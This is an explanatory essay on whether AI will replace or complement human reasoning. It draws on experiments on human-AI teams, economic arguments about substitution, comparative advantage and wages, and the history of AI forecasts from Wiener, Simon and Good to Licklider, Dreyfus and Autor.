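# Will AI replace or complement human reasoning? Expectations, evidence and forecasts

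## What it means for a machine to replace or complement human thinking

The dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) will replace or complement human reasoning is almost as old as the field. Since the 1950s, some people have expected machines to take over analytical thinking, while others have expected them to work alongside people and make human thinking more valuable. Both views have serious supporters in late 2026. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said in October that if he ran it today he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff economists. Furman (2026) defends this view in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, though he admits that the reaction was mostly negative, even among friends and former colleagues. The mathematician Po-Shen Loh seems to expect the opposite. Loh (2026) argues in *Why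 Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* that advances in AI will create more jobs than there are people to fill them in any industry that commits itself to human flourishing, because people will have to stay in charge of systems more capable than themselves.

Furman and Loh could both be right, because Furman is comparing two sources of economic analysis and Loh is predicting how much work will be left for people. The word "replace" is used for both subjects and for a third, which is a large part of why the debate makes little progress.

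### Capability, joint performance and economic value

Whether a machine reasons better than a person is a question about capability, and giving both the same problems can answer it. Whether a person still adds anything to what the machine does alone is a question about joint performance, which requires also testing the person and machine together. A third question, about economic value, is whether anyone will pay for human thinking. Tests of reasoning can't settle this, because pay depends on prices and on what else people could buy.

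Some writers separate the question of what machines can do from the question of whether they will replace people. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) accept that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. They still expect mathematicians to have a profession, based more on understanding, judgement and communication than on being first to prove a theorem. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, assumes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that machines will be able to do research-level mathematics, and asks what mathematical research is for.

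Economists often assume that machines will outperform people and then work out the consequences, and readers often miss that this is an assumption. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey what would happen to growth and wages if machines could do essentially all work. People cite the survey as a forecast that AI will outperform human reasoning, but it assigns no probability to that or any other scenario.

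Substitution means that a machine does a piece of thinking in place of a person. Complementarity means that either one makes the other's contribution more valuable.

### Why one kind of reasoning is a poor guide to another

"Reasoning" in this debate covers proof, diagnosis, planning, causal explanation and judgement under uncertainty. These have less in common than the single word suggests, and proof, where machines have surprised people most, is the least like the others.

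Tao's October lecture slides, *Math 2.0* (2026), list what makes proof unusual. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check one mechanically. A proof needs no laboratory or data from the world, and an enormous written literature is available for training. AI developers could therefore let their systems practise on a vast scale and check every attempt. Diagnosis shares some of these advantages, since a scan is a digital file, but a doctor also notices how a patient walks into the room. Fully testing a plan requires carrying it out, and testing a causal explanation often requires an experiment. Judgement under uncertainty is the hardest to check, because chance also affects how a decision turns out, so a single outcome is weak evidence about the reasoning behind it.

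Tao thinks AI performance is "extremely jagged" within mathematics as well as across fields. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that once machines have proved results as large as the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the human part is deciding which mathematics is interesting and worth doing. He ​argues that no proof checker can mark that choice right or wrong.

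Tao's list explains why machines became good at proof early. It also suggests that progress in diagnosis or planning may follow a different schedule, and that success in one column of the list is weak evidence about the others. It gives no reason to think that machines will never do diagnosis or planning well.

### Augmentation without synergy

Measures of joint performance can mislead, depending on the baseline. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the same person without it. Synergy, the stricter standard, means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. A system can easily achieve augmentation without achieving synergy.

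Two experiments illustrate this. They used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy, and differed only in the task. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is a large augmentation effect. But the AI alone was right 73% of the time, four points more than people using it. A manager who only compared the staff's accuracy before and after they got the AI would have declared a success, but also testing the AI alone would have raised the question of whether the staff were needed.

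But with photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and the two together reached 90%, which is synergy as well as augmentation. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that whoever is better at a task also knows better when to trust the other party, so people overruled the AI at the right moments when judging birds, which they were good at, and at the wrong moments when judging hotel reviews, which they were bad at. This hypothesis is plausible. The hotel-review pattern is the usual one. In an updated analysis of experiments with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again find augmentation on average and no synergy.

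Augmentation is still the right standard where law, ethics or safety rules out letting the machine work alone. If a doctor must sign the diagnosis, the useful comparison is between doctors with the tool and doctors without it. But this comparison does not prove that the doctor is needed.

Two imperfect reasoners can be more accurate together than either is alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a disease, and that a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is only about 6.5%, because there are so many healthy people that false alarms far outnumber correct ones. If both flag the same patient, the chance rises to about 83%, which is enough to justify a risky treatment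 that one flag alone could not.

All of this depends on the doctor and the AI making their mistakes independently. They might do so if the AI works from old records and laboratory results and the doctor from what she sees at the bedside. If both read the same X-ray, the second opinion mostly repeats the first and the gain nearly vanishes. What a person adds to a strong machine therefore depends on whether the person has information the machine lacks, and how the two rank on a test matters less than one might expect.

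### How easily one thing stands in for another

Economists approach the price of human thinking through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to the price of a second, the elasticity is the percentage by which buyers increase the quantity of the first relative to the second.

Left shoes and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because nobody buys extra left shoes however cheap they become. The elasticity is infinite for goods so alike that buyers take whichever costs less. Most goods lie between these extremes, and a good's share of spending grows as it becomes more plentiful if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Trammell and Korinek explain why in an earlier version of their survey. If a good becomes 1% more plentiful relative to others, its relative price has to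 fall by 1% divided by the elasticity before buyers will take the extra supply. With an elasticity of one half, the price falls by 2%, which outweighs the extra 1% sold, so the good's share of spending shrinks. With an elasticity of two, the price falls by only half a per cent, so the share grows. They give two examples from economic history. Food is a poor substitute for other things, so it took up a larger share of people's incomes when it was scarce. Factory goods are good substitutes for handmade ones, so people spent a growing share of their money on them as they became plentiful.

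If machine thinking becomes plentiful, the share of spending that goes to human thinking will depend on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If the elasticity is below one, they are gross complements, and spending shifts towards human thinking because it has become scarce. If it is above one, they are gross substitutes, and a growing share goes to machines. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity between labour and capital as a whole at one or below, but it is not yet known whether AI will raise it above one.

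Even when workers' share of total output falls, their wages rise if output grows faster than that share shrinks. But in the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace one for one (perfect substitutes) earn exactly what the equivalent AI costs, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper.

### A role for everyone, at some wage

Many economists argue that even if machines become better than people at everything, comparative advantage should determine who does each task. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, explains that the party with the comparative advantage in a task is the one that gives up the least other output by doing it, even if it is worse at every task. The principle goes back to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, recounts that Herbert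 Simon, one of the founders of AI, was already applying it to people and machines in 1960.

If an AI can do either 100 analyses or 20 client reports in an hour, and a person can do one of either, the AI is faster at both. But the AI gives up five analyses for each report it writes, while the person gives up only one, so the person has the comparative advantage in reports.

For example, a firm might have ten hours of AI time and one hour of a person's time, and owe its clients 20 reports. If the person does an analysis, the AI spends one hour on the reports and nine on analyses, and the firm ends the day with 901 analyses. If the person writes a report instead, the AI writes the other 19 in 57 minutes, and the firm ends with 905. The firm therefore gains four analyses by having the person write a report, even though the AI writes reports twenty times as fast.

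Suppose that AI time costs 2 dollars an hour and that anyone can buy as much of it as they like. An hour of AI time produces twenty reports, so a report is worth 10 cents. The person produces one report an hour, so no firm will pay them more than 10 cents an hour. They would earn even less by switching to analyses, at 2 cents an hour. The person is in the job where they have a comparative advantage, and the firm gains from the arrangement, but the person earns too little to live on.

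*We Won’t be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, generalizes the example to an economy where computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. It finds that wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what the worker does, which in the example is a twentieth of an AI hour. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* concludes that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food. However, the 2 dollars in the example is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before such machines existed, because computing power remains valuable and human work saves some of it.

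The optimistic case approaches the same assumption from the other side. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, imagines a unit of computing power that could produce 1,000 dollars of value an hour as a doctor or 2,000 dollars as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only 200 dollars an hour, but using the machine as a doctor would mean giving up the more valuable engineering work, so the human sees the patient. Smith says explicitly that this requires computing power to be limited in some way that human labour is not. If AI time in the earlier example were scarce enough to sell for 2,000 dollars an hour, the person's report would be worth 100 dollars, even though nobody's abilities had changed.

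Smith adds that the argument holds however much computing power there is, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for AI, which raises its opportunity cost. This is the weakest step, because the person's wage follows the price of one hour of AI time, and that price can fall while the total value of AI time rises sharply. Smith also concedes that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, which did not help them once the land and care they needed had more profitable uses.

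The example also biases the result by assuming that the AI is better at everything. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that need several capabilities at once. In that model, a person who is weaker than the AI at one capability can still earn more than the rental price of a machine if their strengths elsewhere, such as in coordination, outweigh the weakness.

### The same tool at another time and price

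Whether a technology complements or substitutes for human thinking depends on the task, the time and the price. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI begins as a tool that complements people, then takes over some essential tasks while people are still needed for others, and finally can replace people in all of them.

Amin and colleagues trace such a shift within a single task. In their model, a person treats an AI's advice as independent evidence, although some of it rests on clues the person already has, and so counts those clues twice. In one case, the person already has 45% of the AI's clues. The pair outperforms either one alone until the AI's evidence is about one and a half times as precise as the person's, so the person can still improve the result when the AI is already the better reasoner. Beyond that point, the double counting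 does more harm than the person's own knowledge does good, and the AI works better alone. A person who weighed the evidence perfectly would still improve the result however precise the AI's evidence became.

Demand can also change whether AI replaces or complements workers. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that AI's effect on workers depends on the economy around it, because people may buy much more of something once automation makes it cheap. If a report takes four hours of drafting and one hour with the client, and an AI takes over the drafting, each report needs one hour of human work instead of five. The total amount of human work then falls if clients order three times as many reports, but rises if they order six times as many.

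A fall in the price of AI time can lead a firm to replace a person with AI, even if demand and ability don't change. In the earlier example, the AI writes 20 reports an hour and the person writes one. If the person won't work for less than 15 dollars an hour and AI time costs more than 300 dollars an hour, a report from the AI costs more than 15 dollars, so the firm hires the person to write reports and uses the AI for analyses. When AI time drops below 300 dollars an hour, the firm uses the AI for reports too.

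## Early expectations that machines would take over analytical work

In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned that automatic machines would undercut human labour on price. He called such a machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and argued that anyone who competes with slaves must accept the same conditions. He said the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". Language Log's *AI panics* reprints long passages of his book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

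Wiener expected the machines to enter offices as well as factories and to take over all work that involves low-level judgement. His main example was a car assembly line controlled by a computer, which would read photoelectric cells and thermometers and send orders to the machinery. He guessed that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to become established, though he said he was no expert on the economics. In his Language Log post, the linguist Mark Liberman calls this a radical underestimate and attributes it to the difficulty of pattern recognition, controlling complex robots, and speech. Wiener had thought the problem of giving machines sense organs was already solved, but this was true only of simple sensors such as thermometers.

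The depression Wiener expected did not come either, but this is a poor test of his argument, because in 1970 no machine could do everything a clerk did. His reasoning about price is the same as in models where AI replaces workers one for one, and it still holds under that assumption.

### The ten-year predictions of 1957

Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell made the most specific early predictions, in a lecture that Simon gave in 1957 and a journal published in early 1958. The economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces much of it. Simon and Newell distinguished problems that can be stated in numbers and solved by a known method from those that can't. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, needs wording that no formula can supply. They thought that most important decisions in organisations were of the second kind, and that computers were starting to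 handle them with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing the best answer.

Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors to a customer's specifications, one machine played a fair game of draughts, and several could play basic chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in a Renaissance style. None of the programs did anything much like drafting a sick-leave policy, and nearly all of them worked on problems whose rules a programmer could write out in full.

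From this evidence, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

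None of this had clearly happened by 1967. The chess prediction is the easiest to date, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the lecture. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important and how much of the work the machine has to do. In 1976 a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem by checking cases in a proof that people had devised. In 1996 a program found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but few mathematicians outside that field had been waiting for the answer. The machine proofs of 2026, almost sixty years after the deadline, satisfy any reading of the prediction.

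When the prediction about music came true depends on which critics one asks. A judge whom Simon considered competent already found the ILLIAC's music interesting in 1957. Many psychologists did adopt computer models of the mind, but most theories in psychology are still neither programs nor statements about programs. Simon nevertheless maintained, in a 1994 interview cited by Langlois, that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess. He could claim this only because the other three were vague.

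Simon also made a much larger claim in the lecture. He said that the world now had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future", for which he gave no date, they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most famous prediction is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing "any work that a man can do". People often date it to 1965, which would make it due in 1985. But Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early predictions for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960, which would make it due in 1980. The 1960 source is Simon's book *The New Science of Management Decision*. The 1965 date comes from *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi treats as the same work under another title in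 his annotated reading list, *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*.

The usual quotation also leaves out Simon's next sentence. After writing that machines would "technologically" be able to do any work, he wrote that people would "economically" keep their greatest comparative advantage in certain jobs, so he did not expect firms to use machines for everything. The jobs he had in mind were some kinds of problem solving, face-to-face services, and work on rough ground, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

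Simon explained his reasoning at greater length in another 1960 work, the essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which is the subject of Langlois's paper. He also forecast there that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to replace people in every function of an organisation. But he added that this "says nothing of how we shall use them". If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, he expected firms to employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Similarly, if computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, executives would handle the grievances and leave the investment decisions to computers.

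Simon's examples show how people and computers would divide the work, but not what the work would pay. Wiener's warning still applies because the executive, like the person who wrote client reports alongside a faster AI, could keep the job but earn less as the price of computer time fell.

Simon expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving ability within a decade, but to take much longer to match human eyes, hands and legs. He argued that engineers could get around this physical limitation by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. Langlois illustrates the point with the American West. Early explorers crossed rough country on foot because human legs can adapt to almost any terrain. Locomotives cannot, so railway companies levelled the ground and laid track. Similarly, a factory can remove most surprises from the path of its machines and leave people to deal with the rest.

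Simon therefore listed the kinds of jobs that would remain: small-scale work not worth automating, maintenance, management of whatever is not routine, design, and personal services. He thought that people would gradually move from the start of the list towards the end, and that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen". Langlois, writing in 2002, thinks these predictions held up remarkably well, since the essay describes the service economy decades in advance and machines were still far from matching human movement and perception. Shalizi thinks Simon was wrong about the long-term effects of computers, as everyone was. Langlois seems to be right about the occupations, but Simon's forecast of what machines would be able to do was wrong by a wide margin.

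Langlois's own extension of the argument has proved less accurate. He expected machines to remain "idiots-savants", each good at a narrow range of well-defined tasks, because narrow machines would be cheaper for mass production even if engineers could build flexible ones. With language models, developers instead spend a great deal on one general system and spread the cost over thousands of uses, many of them as loosely defined as Simon's sick-leave policy.

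### Machines that design machines

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British mathematician I. J. Good considered what would happen once machines could design better machines. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so he reasoned that the main difficulty was to reach the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, much more money would probably buy the intelligence of a baby, and a little more would buy that of a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would advance explosively, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

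*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one than people can, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

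By definition, such a machine would be a better designer than any person, but whether an explosion follows depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit into two years. But if each takes twice as long, because the easy improvements come first or because building and testing are slow, five redesigns take 31 years. We can't tell from the definition or the story of the lizard which case is real, although Good considered the explosion beyond question.

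He doubted that machine intelligence would have a ceiling, but he considered the possibility. If it did, he wrote in 1962, computers would be merely "fantastically useful" for looking things up, translating, and writing music and poetry, most of which gifted people would find uninspired.

Good repeatedly revised his estimate of when a useful artificial brain would arrive. Muehlhauser found that in 1959 he expected one in about 20 years, with a range of 13 to 30. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 guess. The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on any of these dates, so their failure doesn't weaken it.

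### Partnership before machine dominance

The idea that people and computers would think together is as old as Good's, and its best-known early statement also allowed for machines eventually taking over, though people often present the two ideas as alternatives. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) compares the partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. But J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became a computer scientist, wrote that symbiosis was probably not the final form of complex technical systems. He was content to avoid argument by "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". Before then, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together.

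Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider said the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He wrote that people would set the goals, "at least in the early years". He disagreed with Simon and Good more about the next few decades than about the eventual outcome. Chess later went through a similar period, when a person with a computer could beat a computer alone.

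J. C. R. Licklider's case for partnership between people and computers began with a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable units, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He was also embarrassed to notice that he had been choosing problems according to how much clerical work they required. He admitted that one person's record was thin evidence, but he used it to support a division of labour in which computers would calculate, plot graphs and test models against data, while people would form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with very unlikely events. Computers would also help to diagnose problems and match patterns, but in a "clearly secondary" role.

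Licklider distinguished symbiosis from some large control systems in which, he observed, the operators were there mainly to do whatever the engineers had failed to automate. He expected a symbiotic partnership to far outdo a person working alone and to process data in ways that no existing machine approached. These expectations are close to the standards of augmentation and synergy.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, aimed only to augment human abilities. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) set out to make individuals more effective by improving the whole system of tools, concepts and methods they work with. Under this approach, a better way of organising notes may help as much as a faster computer. He defined success as a person understanding a complex problem sooner or better, or solving one that had been out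 of reach. His definition didn't include a comparison with a machine working alone, presumably because no machine of 1962 could have competed. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* traces his work from his 1951 idea of people exploring information through display screens to a public demonstration in 1968.

Licklider and Engelbart predicted timing more accurately than their contemporaries. Licklider imagined that in 10 or 15 years, a network of "thinking centers" would combine the functions of libraries and computers and connect to individual users over telephone lines. The first computers joined the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in 1969. This kind of prediction was easier to get right because it required faster machines and better connections but no theory of how people think.

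### Dreyfus and other doubters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and later expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that early success on simple problems had repeatedly led AI researchers to make grand claims and then run into unexpected difficulty. He thought this happened because people and computers work differently. People use context to settle what an ambiguous sentence means and recognise objects without being aware of how they do it, whereas programs of the time could use only what their programmers had spelled out.

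Langlois illustrates a closely related difficulty, the frame problem, with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of making a midnight snack. The task is trivial for a person, who ignores nearly everything that could logically matter. A computer lacks the background knowledge to do this, so it has to work out that each of an endless number of possibilities is irrelevant.

Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but, after reading it, concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded to it at the time, and often misrepresented it when they did. By the mid-1970s, most of them had learned for themselves how hard the problem was. In Britain, a critical report by James Lighthill led the government to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

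But Dreyfus went further than his evidence allowed. He wrote that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to look beyond digital computers. Muehlhauser points out that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the methods of the day. He was right that researchers would have to look beyond those methods, but wrong about digital computers themselves, which became able to handle ambiguity and context once programmers stopped writing out the rules and let the programs learn from huge numbers of examples.

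Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, saying in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might require a machine whose components have easily described functions only in groups, not individually. This fairly describes the neural networks behind today's AI, although they run on ordinary digital chips. Shannon gave no date for such a machine, and in 1963 he thought that computers smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

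The Bell Labs engineer John Pierce was blunter. When the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky bet at the same 1961 discussion that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) also expressed doubt, writing that a "colossal job" remained.

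### Errors of timing, order and direction

The optimists' worst errors were about timing. Simon's and Good's predictions failed, as did Minsky's 1967 prediction that machines would master nearly every part of the intellect within a generation. But these famous predictions make the whole field look more confident than it was. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers gave no dates, and enthusiasts may have been more willing than doubters to publish their predictions. The most extreme prediction of the period, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that attributed it to Minsky. He denied having said it, and the article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought they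 would take more than 50.

Early forecasts were wrong about timing partly because they were wrong about the order in which machines would acquire abilities. Many early researchers believed that all intelligent behaviour rested on a few general principles, and that a program that mastered chess would reveal them. Deep Blue mastered chess using a method that was of little use for anything else. Simon was right that hands and legs would be harder than calculation and planning, but he and Newell predicted that machines would master chess and produce original mathematics within the same ten years. Machines reached those two goals almost thirty years apart. Between the two, they became good at recognising patterns, a task Licklider had assigned mainly to people.

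Good was more perceptive about language. In 1962 he argued that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if near-perfect machine translation became possible. Neither happened for sixty years, and then language models made large advances in both within a few years of each other.

Fewer of the errors were about what machines would eventually be able to do, and the sceptics made the clearest one. Dreyfus understood the flaws in the programs of 1965 better than Simon did, but he was wrong about where digital computers could lead. Simon's example of the stenographers was also wrong, since machines took over most dictation, though he offered it only as an illustration. In 2020, Conversable Economist took the 1957 lecture as a sign that the people who know a technology best may be too excited to see how hard the remaining problems are. This is a good reason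 to distrust enthusiasts' dates, but a much weaker reason to think their predictions will never come true, because machines did eventually become chess champions and prove important theorems.

Wiener and Simon also disagreed about what would happen to workers. Wiener expected machines to ruin the market for human labour, while Simon expected people to move into other jobs. Over the following decades people did move into other jobs, but nobody in that time built the machines both men were writing about, which could do nearly all human work.

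## Arguments that humans and machines would divide the work

By the 1990s, most offices had computers, but the mass unemployment Wiener predicted had not happened. In the United States, graduates' wages had been rising relative to other workers' since about 1980, while their employers were buying computers. Many economists concluded that computers took over some kinds of thinking and made others more valuable, and they tried to work out which were which.

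Writers who expect people and machines to keep dividing the work disagree about why. Some think machines cannot do certain kinds of thinking. Others think machines can do them, but not much better than people. A third group accepts that machines may one day be able to replace people, but argues that we should build a different kind of machine. A more capable machine could refute a claim about what machines can't do, but not one about what people should build.

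### Routine tasks and tacit knowledge

The most influential claim about what machines can't do came from the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), they called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to program them. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. They expected computers to complement people in non-routine mental work, such as testing hypotheses, diagnosing illness and managing staff, because cheap computing makes people who can interpret the results more productive. They expected little effect on non-routine manual work, such as cleaning or driving a lorry.

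They tested the idea using US government descriptions of what each occupation involved between 1960 and 1998. Where computers spread fastest, people spent less of their working time on routine tasks and more on non-routine mental ones. They estimated that their model could explain about 60% of the shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998.

This is good evidence about the computers of those decades. But the definition of "routine" depends on what programmers can write down, so the boundary was likely to move once someone found another way to make programs.

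Levy and Murnane's book *The New Division of Labor* (2004) contains the best-known example of a shift in the boundary between human and machine work. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce a driver's behaviour when turning left across oncoming traffic, because the driver has to take in so much at once. They had good reason for doubt, since the best entrant in a desert race for driverless vehicles, held in March 2004 by the US defence research agency DARPA, covered less than eight miles of a course of about 140. But five vehicles finished a similar course the following year, and in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write out all the rules; engineers trained much of the software on recorded examples instead.

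Autor named the underlying obstacle Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that we know more than we can tell. People crack eggs, recognise a bird from a glimpse and write persuasive paragraphs without being able to say exactly how. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor wrote that engineers can get around the problem by simplifying the machine's surroundings, as Simon had suggested, or by letting the machine infer the rules from examples. Autor doubted that inference from examples would soon be enough, because what makes something a chair, for instance, depends on its purpose as well as its appearance.

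Language models then learned to write persuasive paragraphs from examples, and Autor changed his argument. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class* (2024), he describes AI's strengths as the reverse of earlier software's, because AI can handle tacit knowledge but is unreliable with facts and procedures. He still hopes AI will complement workers, but now because it could help people with less training do some expert work, as when a nurse takes on tasks that once required a doctor. The 2003 theory gives no reason to expect this, though it may happen.

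Research on "hybrid intelligence" started from a similar list of human and machine strengths. Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Intelligence*, define it as synergy between people and AI in which each keeps learning from the other. They describe machines as consistent and good at weighing many factors, and people as flexible, creative and empathetic. People can also spot what psychologists call "broken-leg" cases. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will make a better prediction. Dellermann and colleagues thought hybrid intelligence was the most likely division of labour for decades to come, because they believed machines with general intelligence were a long way off.

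One of their own examples, the Go program AlphaGo, undermines this forecast. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on the moves of human experts. In 2017 DeepMind reported that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, had learned without any human games and won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

They also assigned intuition to people. But in *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (2026), Cambria, Mao and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, argue that neural networks excel at modelling intuition. They ask readers to suppose that either all cats are male and all dogs female, or the reverse. Logic cannot settle which is more plausible, but they say most men in Western culture find it obvious that the dogs would be male. They think both brains and neural networks reach such answers through similarities between patterns of activity.

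The broken-leg example is a better argument for keeping people involved, but only when the person knows something the machine doesn't, as the doctor at the bedside does.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide thinking differently, into prediction and judgement. They define prediction broadly, as using the information you have to produce information you don't have. Judgement means working out how much each possible outcome matters. They treat AI as a fall in the price of prediction. When coffee gets cheaper, people buy more coffee and more sugar to put in it. Similarly, they argue, cheaper prediction should make judgement more valuable.

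Suppose there is a 20% chance of rain and you would pay 3 dollars to avoid carrying an umbrella all day. If getting wet would bother you as much as losing 10 dollars, your average loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 2 dollars, so it is better to leave it. If you are wearing a suit and getting wet would cost you 50 dollars, your average loss is 10 dollars, so it is better to take it. The forecast is the same on both days, and you could not learn from a better forecast how much you mind getting wet.

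But Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb accept that machines could learn to predict human judgement, including how much a person minds a particular outcome, from enough examples of people's choices. Developers have since done something similar on a huge scale by training language models on people's ratings of different answers. If machines can predict judgement, its price may fall along with the price of other predictions.

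People still have the authority to decide whose discomfort counts and how much. This authority doesn't depend on their being better than machines at anything, but it may not provide much work, since a machine can keep applying a preference that a person has stated once. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in her contribution to *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate among strategy scholars, argues that firms refine their goals while they make a plan. If so, there would be more work for people, because someone has to keep checking that the plan still reflects the firm's goals.

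### Felin and Holweg's argument from flight

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that the way AI learns prevents it from producing new knowledge. A language model learns which words tend to go together in text that people have written, so they think its answers can only reflect what people have already said. But new knowledge often starts with a belief that goes against the existing evidence. People can hold such a belief, develop a theory of what would make it come true, and run experiments to produce the missing evidence. Felin and Holweg conclude that AI should not replace people in decisions under uncertainty, though they expect it to be useful for routine ones.

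Their main example is powered flight. By 1900 people had been trying to fly for centuries, and some had died. The scientist Joseph LeConte had pointed out that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds, such as an ostrich or emu, could fly, and that the largest flying birds took off with difficulty. He concluded that human flight was impossible, and the astronomer Simon Newcomb agreed. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he had not "the slightest molecule of faith" in it. Anyone who gave extra weight to expert opinion would have become more doubtful. When Samuel Langley's aircraft failed in front of a crowd in 1903, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about nine weeks after Langley's failure.

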